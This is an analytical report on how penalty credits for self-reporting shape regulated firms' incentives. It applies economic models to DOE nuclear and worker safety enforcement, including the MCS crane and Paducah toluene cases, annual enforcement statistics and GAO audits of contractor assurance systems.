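Self-reporting saves on inspections, but someone has to process each report, including reports of violations that the regulator would never have found. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a report saves the cost of an inspection multiplied by p, the chance of inspection, and adds the cost of processing multiplied by 1 − p. With a 10 percent chance of inspection and a $50,000 inspection, the regulator saves $5,000 on average, so a report is worthwhile only if it costs less than about $5,600 to process. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that a regulator may do better not to ask for reports of the least harmful violations. DOE's thresholds for the NTS have much the same effect.

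Self-reporting may also save nothing if the inspectors have to be there anyway. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of police posted at a roadside, whose number would hardly fall if a few drivers confessed to speeding. DOE keeps staff at its sites for many reasons besides enforcement, and they stay whether or not the contractor reports itself.

Early repair may then be the more valuable result. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, added clean-up to the model. Firms that stay silent clean up only when the regulator catches them, while firms that report always clean up when it is worth doing. If the regulator catches one hidden leak in ten, the other nine continue. If stopping a leak costs $200,000 and prevents $1 million of harm, each additional report is worth far more to the public than the inspection it saves.

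Delay reduces that benefit. The business school ESMT Berlin describes a model by a researcher named Sun in which the regulator pays firms a subsidy for disclosing violations. The subsidy shrinks with each day since the last inspection. DOE's 20-day guideline also rewards speed, but more crudely, since a report on day 2 earns the same credit for promptness as one on day 19.

A firm can also report a minor violation to draw attention away from a serious one. Kaplow and Shavell address this in a version of the model with many kinds of violation. The regulator still checks firms that report minor violations, and checks them more often the less they admit to. Only firms that confess to the worst violations are exempt. If any report exempted a firm from checks, firms would have a reason to report trivial violations.

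### Why a firm might prefer not to know

The discussion so far assumes that the company already knows about its violation. Many companies have to search for violations first, and they can decide not to. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) starts from the premise that firms can audit themselves more cheaply and effectively than regulators can, but are often afraid to.

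The Coors Brewing Company's experience gave other firms a reason for that fear. During a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, the company found that beer spilled during manufacturing was causing illegal ethanol emissions. It disclosed this, and the state's health department sought more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, say that the department would never have known about the violations without the company's review.

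In the model, a firm cannot fix a problem until it has paid for an audit. The audit leaves behind documents and informed employees, so the regulator is more likely to discover any problem the firm then leaves unfixed. In one example, the audit raises the chance of detection from 15 to 30 percent.

Suppose, with those figures, that a hidden leak will do $1 million of harm. An audit to find it costs $100,000 and the repair costs $600,000, so the firm could prevent the harm for $700,000. The regulator sets the fine at $3.33 million, because a 30 percent chance of paying it makes the expected fine $1 million. A firm that has found the leak will pay $600,000 for the repair to avoid that expected fine. But a firm that never looks has only a 15 percent chance of paying, which makes its expected fine $500,000, so it saves $200,000 on average by skipping the audit and repair.

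The audit might also uncover a leak that would cost $1.5 million to repair, more than the harm it does. In the model, society is best off if the firm leaves that leak alone, but the firm's expected fine has doubled from $500,000 to $1 million only because it looked. Companies complained about this extra risk. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that the other distortion gets less attention. A firm that looks and repairs avoids an expected fine of only $500,000, though it prevents twice that much harm.

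They propose higher fines for firms that did not investigate. If those firms were fined $6.67 million and the others $3.33 million, each firm would expect to pay $1 million for an unrepaired leak, and an audit would no longer increase the expected fine. But a regulator can rarely tell how hard a firm looked, so they suggest three kinds of indirect evidence.

- **How the regulator found out.** Internal audit documents suggest that the firm had investigated. In their numerical example, 70 percent of the investigating firms that the regulator catches have such a document, against 20 percent of the others. Both kinds of firm expect to pay exactly the harm if the fine is four-thirds of the harm when a document turns up and eight times the harm when none does. (The article prints "one-third," but its sums work only with four-thirds.)
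- **Whether the firm reported the problem.** The regulator charges $1 million for a leak that the firm reports and $6.67 million for one that it discovers itself. A firm that looks and conceals then expects to pay $2 million, and one that never looks expects to pay $1 million. Auditing and repairing costs $700,000, so that becomes the best choice.
- **Whether the firm would have fixed the problem had it known.** The regulator adds a further fine if it finds a problem that was clearly worth repairing, since a firm that had looked would have repaired it. Pfaff and Sanchirico call this "inverse negligence." An ordinary negligence rule charges a careful firm nothing and a careless one for the harm. Under theirs, the careful firm pays for the harm and the careless one pays extra.

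DOE combines the last two through its reporting credit and its rule on self-disclosing events. But the contractor in the worked example still has little financial reason to search. If it looks, finds the violation and reports it, it loses $402,570 of fee. If it never looks and DOE discovers the violation, it loses the same amount of fee and, with a thorough correction, also pays half of one day's base penalty, or $65,500. At a detection probability of 10 percent, the expected cost of not looking is about $46,800.

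At 10 percent, this contractor does better to report a known violation than to conceal it, but does far better not to know about it. Even if an audit were free, searching would save the contractor money only if DOE was at least 86 percent likely to find the violation without help. This comparison leaves out the most important reason to search, since an undiscovered violation may cause an accident that costs the contractor much more than the fine. If a violation is unlikely to cause an accident, a larger discount on the fine would not encourage the contractor to search, because the fine for a reported violation is already zero. DOE would have to let the contractor keep more of its fee, or charge more for violations the contractor should have found.

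### Whether leniency weakens deterrence

Preventing violations, finding them and reporting them are separate decisions. A firm spends money on prevention if that costs less than the violations it expects to avoid. It looks for violations if it expects knowing about them to save more than the search costs. It reports them if that costs less than concealing them. A heavy fine for every violation encourages prevention but makes audits risky. A full pardon for every reported violation encourages audits and reports but gives firms less reason to prevent violations.

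In 1996, the law professor David Dana objected to proposals to give firms immunity for violations found in their own audits. As Pfaff and Sanchirico describe his argument, immunity would weaken firms' incentives to prevent and fix violations. A company could save money on maintenance, audit itself at the end of the year, report what it found and pay nothing.

Kaplow and Shavell's answer is to measure the discount against what the firm expected to pay, which is usually far less than the official penalty. With a 5 percent chance of detection, the contractor in the worked example conceals its violation and expects to lose about $217,000. DOE could let a contractor that reports keep about $186,000 of its fee, which would bring the cost of reporting down to the same $217,000. The contractor would then be willing to report, and because a violation would still cost it as much on average as before,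 the public would get the repair without losing any deterrence.

This works only if the discount is no bigger than necessary, but DOE does not know each contractor's detection probability. Suppose it offered the same $217,000 terms to a contractor with a 50 percent chance of detection. That contractor would expect to lose about $2.17 million by concealing the violation, so it would have reported it even for the ordinary loss of $402,570. The extra leniency would cut its loss by almost half and gain DOE nothing. A regulator can limit this problem by giving less credit for violations that were likely to be discovered anyway.

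The regulator also has to keep looking for violations at firms that do not report. If it cuts inspections because reports are coming in, violations are less likely to be detected and concealment becomes attractive again. Pfaff and Sanchirico compare the readiness this requires to that of a peacetime military, and note that advocates of self-reporting tend to leave out its cost. Firms that have chosen not to investigate themselves have nothing to report, so the regulator must carry out some of the inspections it threatens.

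If a discount for reporting has become too generous to deter violations, the regulator can raise the penalty for concealment. It can then raise the penalty for reported violations too, and firms will still have reason to report. Kaplow and Shavell, and also Innes, find that severe penalties for firms that stay silent cost little to maintain, because most violators report and never pay them. DOE can do this only to a limited extent because its daily penalty is capped and the criminal provision is narrow, though it has some discretion over how many days it counts.

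Deliberate violations need separate treatment because a firm that plans to break a rule can also plan to report itself. The limits on DOE's penalty waiver remove much of the benefit of such a plan. Employees' interests may differ from the firm's. In a model by Angelucci and Han, promising employees a lower sanction for confessing than they would expect for staying silent increases deterrence without more audits, even though the promise makes the misconduct itself more tempting. They recommend a separate scheme for employers, with only a partial reduction in sanctions.

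The size of the penalty reduction also seems to matter in practice. Guerrero and Innes compared American state laws from 1989 to 2003 and found that limited immunity for self-reported violations tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it.

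## A refused credit: the crane at Portsmouth

Mid-America Conversion Services (MCS) was the contractor at two DOE plants, one at Portsmouth in Ohio and one near Paducah in Kentucky. The plants convert depleted uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive by-product of uranium enrichment, into a more stable oxide and hydrofluoric acid. In September 2021 a crew at Portsmouth used a crane that was overdue for inspection, and MCS noticed the next day. In January 2026 DOE fined the company $393,000 for this and other failures at the plant. It gave MCS no reduction for finding the problem or correcting it.

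### Monday's night shift

MCS had scheduled the crane's monthly and annual inspections for the morning of Wednesday, September 22, 2021. Several jobs that needed the crane were due that night, after the inspections. According to the Department of Energy's *Final Notice of Violation* (2026), MCS moved the jobs to Monday night to finish them early but left the inspections on Wednesday. The crew therefore had written orders to do work that MCS's procedures prohibited before the crane was inspected. The loads weighed between 2,000 and 14,500 kilograms, according to the Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notice of Violation, Mid-America Conversion Services, LLC* (2024).

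The crew had several chances to catch the mistake. Two checklists would have made them look at the inspection date, but they assumed someone had already completed both. The person who led the pre-job briefing did not go through the procedures with them, and no one called a time-out. The procedures also conflicted, since one prohibited using any equipment past its inspection date and another allowed an inspection to run late by up to 25 percent of the normal interval. Workers later told investigators they had thought the extension applied.

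The crane did not fail, and the lifts harmed no one. MCS put eleven people on a fact-finding review and began a causal analysis on September 23. It concluded that the incident was "solely the result of a human performance issue," because the crew would have prevented it by following MCS's procedures. MCS also changed one procedure so that workers completing the checklist would tag a crane out of service if they found it past its inspection date.

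DOE then received allegations of poor analysis of hazards and accident causes, poor work planning, and unqualified workers at the plant from 2019 to 2022. In its notices, DOE does not identify who made the allegations. DOE investigated, sent MCS its findings in August 2023, met with the company that November, and issued the preliminary notice on February 20, 2024.

DOE cited three Severity Level II violations:

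- **Management processes.** MCS's planning, training and supervision had failed to stop the crew from using the crane.
- **Training and qualification.** On at least five occasions, MCS had loaded hydrofluoric acid into tankers or railcars without the qualified staff it needed to respond to a leak. A maintenance supervisor who had not finished qualifying had also signed off on tests of the acid vapor alarms.
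- **Quality improvement.** MCS had not found and corrected the causes of the crane incident.

The second violation was unrelated to the crane. The third was for the quality of MCS's investigation into the first, and it carried its own base penalty.

### The claim and the answer

MCS contested all three violations in April 2024. It asked DOE to withdraw them or lower them to Level III, and argued that DOE had treated other contractors more leniently. At current rates, the base penalties at Level III would have totaled $78,600. But MCS might well have paid nothing, since DOE's policy is to propose fines for Level III violations that resemble earlier ones the contractor failed to correct.

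MCS also asked for credit, pointing out that it had discovered the use of the crane within a day and had taken steps to prevent a repeat. The Department of Energy (DOE) accepted that MCS had found the lapse promptly, but called it "a symptom of the underlying noncompliance, which MCS did not identify." In DOE's view, the underlying violation was a set of management weaknesses that allowed MCS to order work for a time when nobody could do it properly. MCS had not identified those weaknesses before the event, so DOE gave no credit for self-identification.

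DOE gave no credit for corrective action either. The new instruction to tag out a crane overdue for inspection depended on the same checklist that the crew had skipped. It also left workers to discover an unsafe crane, when managers could have scheduled the inspection properly or taken the crane out of service before its inspection lapsed. MCS had removed the 25 percent extension from its procedures, but had not listed the confusion over it among the causes of the incident.

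On training, MCS said it had issued guidance on the limits of what trainees could do and had interviewed staff to check that they understood it. It argued that its supervisors were qualified to watch the acid transfers because their training covered everything an operator had to know. DOE compared the two qualifications and found that operators had to complete eight four-hour shifts and four acid transfers, while supervisors did not have to work any acid transfer shifts.

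DOE changed its account of this violation after reading MCS's reply but did not reduce the proposed penalty. In 2024 it had faulted MCS for usually having one qualified worker in the field when it needed two. In 2026 it found that MCS had needed a qualified operator to watch the transfer line and that none of the workers present held that qualification.

MCS also objected to DOE's 2024 statement that MCS had not conducted a causal analysis, since it had begun one three days after the lifts. DOE replied that this analysis covered the use of the crane, not the three broader violations. MCS could hardly have analyzed those violations in 2021, before DOE had defined them. But MCS received DOE's findings almost eight months before it replied to the preliminary notice, and DOE found no evidence that MCS had used that time to analyze the violations.

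The fine rose from $382,500 in the preliminary notice to $393,000 in the final one, or from $127,500 to $131,000 per violation. The entire increase was an inflation adjustment, which DOE can apply to violations that happened before the adjustment. Contesting the preliminary notice for almost two years therefore added $10,500 to the fine.

The final notice gave MCS 30 days to accept the fine, request a hearing or announce that it would go to court. If it chose court, it would still have had to pay within 60 days of announcing that choice. DOE's notices don't show which option MCS chose, so MCS did not necessarily pay the $393,000 that DOE imposed.

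### Whether the policy required a refusal

DOE's enforcement policy, as published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), supports a distinction between a symptom and an underlying violation. For self-disclosing events, DOE considers whether the contractor could reasonably have detected "any of the underlying noncompliances that contributed to the event." For corrective action, it considers whether the contractor addressed only the specific violation or the general area of concern. MCS's new tagging instruction was narrow by that standard. DOE could have raised each penalty by 50 percent for poor correction, for a total of $589,500, but chose not to.

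The case for denying all credit for identification is weaker. When a lift with an overdue crane goes smoothly, someone has to compare the date of the lift with the date of the last inspection to discover the lapse, whereas an accident is obvious. Using the crane was also itself a breach, because DOE requires contractors to follow their quality assurance programs. DOE normally gives some credit for what a contractor's self-monitoring finds, even if the contractor missed earlier chances to find it. DOE did not explain in its notices how MCS noticed the lapse, so it is unclear whether self-monitoring found it. DOE gave MCS none of the 50 percent credit for finding the lapse, though it could have given part of it.

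Some of DOE's own evidence also weakens the claim that MCS did not identify the underlying problem. In its fact-finding review, MCS had recorded that two managers moved the jobs forward, and that "in hindsight, they shouldn't have made it to night orders." DOE quoted this passage to show that MCS knew about the scheduling error and did not correct the weakness behind it. That is a good reason to refuse credit for correction but a poor one to refuse credit for identification, unless only what MCS knew before the lifts counts. DOE did take that position, but under it no investigation after September 20, however good, could have earned the identification credit.

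MCS's best hope was the exception for a single lapse by staff who generally follow adequate procedures. It said the event was isolated and had never happened again. But it also insisted that its employees had knowingly ignored their training and the rules, which made it harder to argue that they generally followed procedures. DOE pointed out that a whole team had failed, including the managers responsible for supervising the work.

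DOE refused credit for the training violation under the rule about self-disclosing events, although no event had disclosed it. DOE's site office had found in a 2022 assessment that the supervisor was missing a qualification, and the lack of qualified staff was among the allegations that led to the investigation. The refusal was still right under the basic rule, because MCS had not found the violation itself.

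DOE did not directly answer MCS's complaint about unequal treatment. It explained that a Level II violation does not require actual harm, but it did not compare the crane case with the others. DOE's policy allows it to depart from its guidance when the circumstances of a case justify doing so, so a contractor has few firm rules to hold DOE to.

### How deeply a contractor should investigate itself

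A better investigation after the lifts could have saved MCS $196,500, half the fine. If MCS had traced the problem to scheduling and supervision and fixed both, DOE would have had no basis for the quality improvement violation, which cost $131,000. MCS could also have earned full credit for corrective action on the management violation, worth $65,500. The identification credit on that violation was worth another $65,500, but to earn it MCS would have had to find the weakness before the crew used the crane.

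But a contractor that investigates more thoroughly also has more to admit. DOE does not issue a Notice of Violation for an isolated minor lapse. A failure of planning, training and supervision is a programmatic problem, which should be reported in the NTS and can be a Level II violation. If the contractor blames a careless crew instead, the problem passes for an isolated lapse as long as DOE does not look closely. At Portsmouth, DOE looked closely only after it received the allegations.

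Candid records can also be used as evidence, as when DOE quoted MCS's fact-finding review. Pfaff and Sanchirico's model of self-auditing includes this risk. Under DOE's policy, if a contractor correcting a Level II or III violation finds more examples with the same root cause, DOE may refrain from further enforcement. This protection is discretionary and does not cover a different problem that the contractor finds along the way.

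It is also hard to know when to stop looking for deeper causes. Almost any mistake at work can be traced to training, planning or supervision, and DOE can always name a deeper cause with hindsight. DOE's objection to the tagging instruction suggests testing a correction by asking whether it would have prevented the event if the same people had made the same mistakes. The instruction fails this test because a crew that skipped the checklist would never have reached it. A rule that no one could schedule a lift until the inspection was complete would have been more likely to prevent the event.

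### The toluene spill at Paducah

DOE treated MCS much more favorably after a more dangerous event at its other plant. On March 9, 2023, a worker for a subcontractor, Omni Services, spilled an open container of adhesive inside a storage tank while relining it near Paducah. The adhesive was about 85 percent toluene, a flammable solvent whose vapor can cause unconsciousness and death in a confined space. An alarm sounded, and a colleague saw that the worker was unsteady. The worker got out with difficulty, and a urine test later confirmed toluene exposure.

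Both companies had made mistakes. MCS was responsible for a machine that should have drawn vapor out of the tank. The machine's circuit breaker had tripped, as it had before, and MCS did not check the machine immediately before the worker went in. Omni had not connected the machine's hose to the tank. MCS did not test the air for toxic vapor before the rescue, and Omni did not make sure that MCS did. The worker wore a mask that filtered the air in the tank, although the adhesive's safety instructions required a separate air supply.

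DOE handled the case under its worker safety rule and cited MCS for two Level I violations but proposed no civil penalty. MCS had completed its analysis of the causes in 15 days, listing one root cause and two contributing causes. In the Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notice of Violation, Mid-America Conversion Services, LLC* (2025), DOE agreed with that analysis and with MCS's planned corrections, so a contractor evidently does not need a long list of causes to satisfy DOE.

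The legal reason for the zero penalty was that DOE had already withheld $402,570 of MCS's fee for fiscal 2023, and it cannot both withhold fee and impose a fine for worker safety violations. According to DOE's *Final Notice of Violation* (2025) to MCS, it withheld the money for safety and health deficiencies that "included" the toluene exposure, so the spill may not account for all of it. Two Level I violations would have had a base penalty of $242,000 for one day, so MCS probably lost more in fee than it would have paid in fines. DOE's notices about the crane mention no loss of fee.

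MCS accepted the Paducah notice but asked for changes in its wording. DOE agreed to describe the worker as "unsteady" instead of "unresponsive." MCS also wanted the notice to mention only the risk of a serious injury, but DOE kept the statement that the spill could easily have killed someone.

Omni did have to pay a fine. The Department of Energy (2025) cited it for one Level I violation and calculated the penalty as follows:

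| Step | Amount | DOE's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Base penalty | $118,000 | One Level I violation |
| 50 percent reduction | −$59,000 | Omni's overall response to the event, including corrective actions |
| 25 percent reduction | −$29,500 | Omni's small staff at the time |
| Penalty | $29,500 | |

None of this was explicitly for self-identification, and the spill had revealed the violations. DOE acknowledged that Omni had promptly reported the event to MCS and cooperated with the investigation, but it did not assign a separate percentage to either. The smaller reduction was for Omni's size, not its conduct.

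Omni accepted the notice and asked for a lower fine or more time to pay. In its *Final Notice of Violation* (2026), issued that August, the Department of Energy (DOE) refused to reduce the fine again but gave Omni 120 days to pay instead of 30. It also restated the base penalty as $121,000, the higher amount in force since December 2024, but left the fine at $29,500. The total reduction was therefore slightly more than the 75 percent DOE described, which would have made the fine $30,250.

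Omni received a 75 percent reduction after an employee nearly died, while MCS received none for a crane incident that hurt no one. The main difference is that Omni accepted the violation and proposed corrections that DOE thought would work, while MCS denied that its management was at fault. A contractor that denies a violation will have difficulty showing that it has corrected the problem. The comparison is imperfect, because the cases fall under separate rules and Omni was a small subcontractor. Both the worker safety policy, which FindLaw reproduces, and the nuclear policy warn contractors not to expect a "cookbook" approach.

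### The missing counterpart

The counterpart to the crane would be a nuclear safety case in which DOE reduced or dropped a fine because the contractor had found the violation itself. A clear example is hard to find in the public record, but three other cases come close in different ways.

The case with the most similar facts is from the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where a contractor processed a batch from a waste plant's collection tank without following approved procedures. The Department of Energy (DOE) sent the contractor an enforcement letter, which it announced in *Enforcement Letter, Savannah River Mission Completion, LLC* (2025). DOE's policy allows a letter when the violation was not significant enough for a notice, or when the contractor's own actions had reduced the need for one. DOE did not say in the announcement which reason applied or who had discovered the violation.

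DOE did reduce part of a nuclear safety fine for Kaiser-Hill, the company that cleaned up the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado. According to EHS Today's *DOE Cites Kaiser-Hill Co. for Nuclear Safety Rule Violations*, DOE proposed a total of $522,500 and gave partial credit on one violation because the company had corrected it promptly and comprehensively. It refused credit on the rest because Kaiser-Hill had identified the problems incompletely, not reported them, or corrected them badly. DOE had therefore treated incomplete identification as a reason to refuse credit well before the crane case.

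The Department of Energy (DOE, 2021) cited a third contractor, Fluor-BWXT Portsmouth, for failures in its radiation protection program while it was cleaning up the older uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth. *DOE Won't Levy Additional Penalties for Poor Radiation Monitoring* (Barber, 2021) reported that the problems dated from 2011 to 2019 and included two Level I violations. DOE imposed no fine because it had already cut $2.6 million from the company's possible fee of $6.7 million. This is hard to reconcile with the published policy, under which a fee decision should not affect a nuclear safety fine, but it matches DOE's more recent guidance.

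Successful self-reports may leave little public record. DOE can close a report within the NTS, which is not open to the public. It publishes Notices of Violation, but these come mostly from the more serious cases and from cases where something went wrong with the contractor's response. A contractor can therefore read in detail why MCS received no credit but find much less about what a successful self-report looks like.

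## Thirty years of reports and penalties at DOE

DOE's published cases contain little information about successful self-reports, but its yearly totals show how often contractors used the NTS and how often DOE fined them. Contractors made 86 reports in 1996 and 264 in 2000, according to the Department of Energy's *2000 Annual Report Price-Anderson Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program*. Over the next five years, the annual number stayed between 193 and 236.

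| | 2000 | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the NTS | 264 | 224 | 222 |
| Notices of Violation | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Civil penalties | $1,691,250 | $1,305,000 | $1,284,250 |
| Part of the penalties that DOE waived for exempt nonprofits | $137,500 | $522,500 | Not given |

The later columns come from the Department of Energy's *2003 Annual Report Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program* (2004) and *2005 Annual Report Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program* (2006). DOE restated the 2003 count as 216 in the 2005 report.

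DOE also collected $225,000 in 2000 through three consent orders, which brought that year's total to $1,916,250. More than half of the total came from a single $1,045,000 notice to Lockheed Martin over the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, where an explosion had injured 11 workers. Because one case can change a yearly total this much, the totals are a poor guide to trends in safety.

The penalties are also small compared with what contractors can earn. *DOE's Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program Should Be Strengthened* (1999), an audit by what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists fees totaling almost $400 million that were available to DOE's major contractors for fiscal 1999. DOE's civil penalties in calendar 1999 came to $1,072,500, or about 0.3 percent of that total.

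### How much DOE took off

In 2005 DOE could have imposed $1,738,000 in penalties but mitigated $453,750 of that, or 26 percent. It did not say how much of the reduction was for self-identification. In the two cases where it explained a reduction, it gave credit for how the contractor had investigated or corrected the problem after an event. The mitigation figures may also include penalties waived for other reasons, since a chart of earlier years lists $522,500 as mitigated, which is exactly what DOE waived for exempt laboratories in 2003.

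In individual cases, Person found that contractors typically saved about 25 percent of the maximum penalty by identifying and reporting a violation, half of what DOE's policy allows. Several saved 50 percent through corrective action. With a 25 percent reduction for reporting, a contractor considering only the fine would benefit from reporting only if the violation was at least 75 percent likely to be detected anyway.

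DOE sometimes rewarded early discovery with a settlement. In 2000 two Hanford contractors paid a combined $150,000 after pipefitters noticed bad welds in waste pipe just before installing it. But in 2003 DOE also settled with the contractor at its Fernald site in Ohio after a DOE employee noticed that a radiation area had lacked warning signs for more than a year. DOE gave weight to the contractor's thorough response and its record of open reporting.

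### The more recent figures

DOE later extended the program to ordinary worker safety, so its recent totals are not directly comparable with the early ones. The DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments' *Fiscal Year 2025 Year-End Report* (2025) lists 18 enforcement outcomes: 12 in worker safety, four in information security and two in nuclear safety. Both nuclear safety outcomes were enforcement letters, so DOE proposed no nuclear safety fine that year.

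Things still went wrong. One of the letters went to the Central Plateau Cleanup Company at Hanford after radioactively contaminated liquid sprayed some workers and others took in radioactive material. DOE criticized the company for relying on assumptions, for not overseeing hazardous work and for weaknesses in how it corrected problems.

In the three later years with available counts, contractors made 222 reports (2019), 194 (2020) and 213 (2021), according to the Department of Energy's *Supporting Statement for Noncompliance Tracking System* (2023), which justified the database to the White House budget office. These counts combine nuclear and worker safety, while the 222 reports in 2005 concerned nuclear safety alone, so nuclear safety reports have almost certainly fallen. Contractors may have become safer or less willing to report, but DOE has also finished cleaning up some sites and periodically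 reviews its reporting thresholds.

### What the ratio of reports to notices can show

In the three years in the table, DOE received 22 to 29 reports for every notice it issued. A contractor deciding whether to report could reasonably conclude that a typical report would not end in a fine.

The ratio of reports to notices can't show what share of violations contractors reported. If they had 250 reportable violations in 2005, their 222 reports would have covered 89 percent of them. If they had 1,000, the same reports would have covered 22 percent. The ratio would be 28 in both cases.

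It is also an unreliable measure of DOE's leniency, because reports and notices do not correspond one to one. One notice can cover several events, and a 2005 notice to a Hanford contractor covered four. Other notices concern events from earlier years, or violations that the contractor never reported. In 2000 DOE's enforcement office reviewed 627 issues that contractors had not entered in the NTS, more than twice the number they had entered. Many of those issues probably broke no nuclear safety rule, but the office did not depend on self-reports alone. It also had few investigators (GAO counted four in 1999), which limited how many notices it could issue.

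Knowing how contractors found the problems they reported would be more useful. In 2006, after ten years of giving credit for finding problems early, the Department of Energy still thought that contractors were waiting for events to reveal problems. It described its sites as "event-driven" and set a goal of moving them to self-identification by the end of fiscal 2008.

### The 1999 audit and a reply to it

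When GAO audited the program in 1999, DOE had issued 33 notices in three years and assessed $1.8 million in penalties. GAO thought the program was a good way to hold contractors accountable. The enforcement office was fairly independent of the managers who ran the sites, gathered evidence before acting, checked that contractors corrected their violations, and published the results. These are reasons to trust DOE's procedures, but GAO did not test whether the program had reduced accidents or whether the credit had increased reporting.

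Its main criticism was that DOE had finished enforceable rules in only two of 11 areas, radiation protection and quality assurance. Training and maintenance were among the nine areas without finished rules.

DOE's field offices also disagreed about where the quality assurance rule applied. Savannah River classified its closed reactors as nuclear facilities, which brought them under the rule. Hanford did not, although its closed reactors also contained radioactive material. While that classification stood, a contractor at Hanford's reactors could treat a quality assurance lapse as outside the program and not report it. DOE's enforcement office thought some contractors may have used the confusion to avoid accountability.

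In 2004, Person disputed GAO's criticism, arguing from enforcement actions since the audit that DOE was penalizing the full range of work that affects nuclear safety. DOE had used the quality assurance rule against lapsed training, poor maintenance and badly chosen suppliers, so the rule applied to some of the areas GAO had said were not covered.

Person's evidence does not show that GAO was wrong in 1999. DOE widened its main safety regulation in 2001, and most of Person's examples came later. A list of violations that DOE penalized also leaves out any that it had no rule to penalize. The evidence better supports the view that DOE had largely closed the gap by 2004.

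### The laboratories that did not have to pay

GAO also questioned the exemption from penalties for nonprofit laboratories. Congress had created it in 1988 mainly because the operators of those laboratories received no fee they could use to pay a fine. In 1993 DOE extended it to all nonprofit educational institutions. DOE still sent exempt operators notices and calculated their penalties, then waived them. From 1996 to 1998 it waived about $605,000, a third of all the penalties it assessed. In 2003 it waived 40 percent, with $385,000 waived for Los Alamos and $137,500 for Livermore.

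By 1999 the original reason for the exemption had mostly disappeared, because all but one of the contractors operating DOE facilities could earn a fee. DOE still wanted to extend the exemption to every nonprofit contractor, arguing that the incentives in their contracts were enough to make them operate safely. GAO answered with the example of Livermore, where DOE assessed $313,125 in penalties for nuclear safety violations in fiscal 1998. The University of California didn't have to pay any of the penalties, and it received 96 percent of its $6.4 million fee. Under the following year's agreement, it could lose at most $252,000 for poor safety and health performance.

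Congress ended the exemption for new contracts in 2005. The U.S. Code now limits a nonprofit's civil penalties to the fee it receives under the contract in a year. GAO had suggested a similar limit as a way to fine universities without putting their other assets at risk.

The exemption could have helped test whether the credit encouraged reporting, because exempt laboratories had no fines to reduce. If the credit was a main reason contractors reported, these laboratories should have reported less than similar contractors that had to pay, and should have reported more once the exemption ended. The test would be imperfect because exempt laboratories still had their reputations and fees to protect. It would also require report counts for each contractor, and in 2023 the Department of Energy said it would publish none of the information it collects through the NTS.

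### Violations that contractors did not report

Contractors can fail to report a violation without trying to hide it. In February 1997 a welder at Oak Ridge died of burns while working in a contaminated area of a closed nuclear facility. DOE's accident investigators found that the contractor, Lockheed Martin Energy Systems, had broken its own procedures. For example, no one was watching for fire, and the supervisor had signed the work permit without inspecting the site that day.

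The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Reporting at Oak Ridge of Potential Noncompliances with DOE Price-Anderson Amendments Act* (1999) identified four potential violations of nuclear safety rules in the welder's work. Lockheed Martin had reported none of them, either in the NTS or in its own tracking system. It had asked DOE's enforcement office whether the nuclear safety law applied to the accident, but only because the death occurred in a nuclear facility. DOE's accident investigators had not recognized the violations either. Both they and Lockheed Martin treated the accident as an industrial safety issue.

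At Fernald in 2005, the contractor recorded its violations but missed the pattern. Over a year, its staff had logged repeated breaches of radiation work permits, including work done without the required technician. DOE's reviewers read the log and recognized a sitewide problem. They also looked at 12 of the contractor's formal radiation protection assessments, which had produced two findings in total, one of them from a DOE employee. DOE gave the contractor no credit and fined it $33,000.

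Contractors still miss such patterns. In 2024 the Office of Enterprise Assessments reported that contractors at nine sites had inadequately managed 25 percent of about 4,000 safety issues, according to GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026). Four contractors had classified hundreds of noncompliances and other deficiencies as suggestions or optional improvements, and corrected them late or not at all. A contractor that labels a violation as a suggestion is unlikely to report it to DOE.

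The DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments also found that six contractors had missed 25 adverse trends in their nuclear safety programs. In another case, a falling object nearly killed a worker, and two more near misses happened before the contractor finished analyzing the first. In its year-end report for 2025, the office listed worker involvement in identifying problems among the "extensive weaknesses" its reviews had found.

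GAO's 2026 audit covered contractor assurance systems, which are the contractor's own arrangements for finding, reporting and correcting problems. It examined one cleanup contractor at each of three sites:

- **Los Alamos.** An independent review in 2023, which the contractor's own senior managers had requested, found that staff were reluctant to enter issues in the tracking system. It also found that managers pressed staff to rate issues as having low significance.
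- **Hanford.** The Central Plateau Cleanup Company checked 33 of its most significant issues and found that it had improperly closed and poorly documented 13 of them. DOE's field office had nevertheless judged the company's system effective.
- **Idaho.** The contractor had 15 radiological events in eight months before it identified the trend. It said it reported them to the NTS, but officials at the headquarters of DOE's cleanup office did not know about them.

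The Los Alamos review is the most direct evidence that people inside a contractor played down problems. It covered all kinds of issues at one contractor, so it does not show how many nuclear safety violations went unreported there or elsewhere. The Idaho case points to a different weakness. The contractor apparently did report the problem, but the managers responsible for cleanup still did not learn of it.

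DOE had never defined an effective assurance system, so its field offices had no common standard for judging one. In a small survey in March 2026, 62 percent of contractor staff called their systems effective, while 67 percent of DOE staff called them only somewhat effective. GAO also found that DOE's cleanup office had not used its contracts to hold the three contractors accountable for how well their systems worked. A contractor that looked hard for its own violations could therefore expect little reward in its fee.

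Workers who go to DOE directly can make up for some of this, as the allegations against Portsmouth's contractor did in the crane case, but they take a personal risk. In 1999 a subcontractor at Portsmouth, Safety and Ecology Corporation, dismissed an employee who had raised safety concerns. The employee won back pay and reinstatement, but the case took about five years because the company appealed. DOE's enforcement office fined the company $55,000 in June 2005, partly because such treatment could discourage other workers from speaking up. It was DOE's first nuclear safety notice for retaliation, about ten years after the program began. The lack of earlier notices could mean that reprisals were rare, or that few workers were willing to spend years proving one.

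### Staffing cuts and rule changes in 2025 and 2026

The Office of Environmental Management, which runs DOE's cleanup of former weapons sites, lost a third of its federal staff between fiscal 2023 and 2025, falling from 1,272 to 856. That left 45 percent of positions vacant, according to Nuclear News' *GAO* (2026), a trade magazine's account of another GAO audit. Acharya (2026) reports in *Congressional watchdog raises alarm over staff shortage at DOE nuclear waste cleanup* that the office reached this point after the Trump administration offered deferred resignations.

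With fewer staff, DOE should be less likely to find violations on its own, but some oversight had lapsed well before these cuts. The cleanup office's headquarters had not carried out its planned assessments of field offices since 2020.

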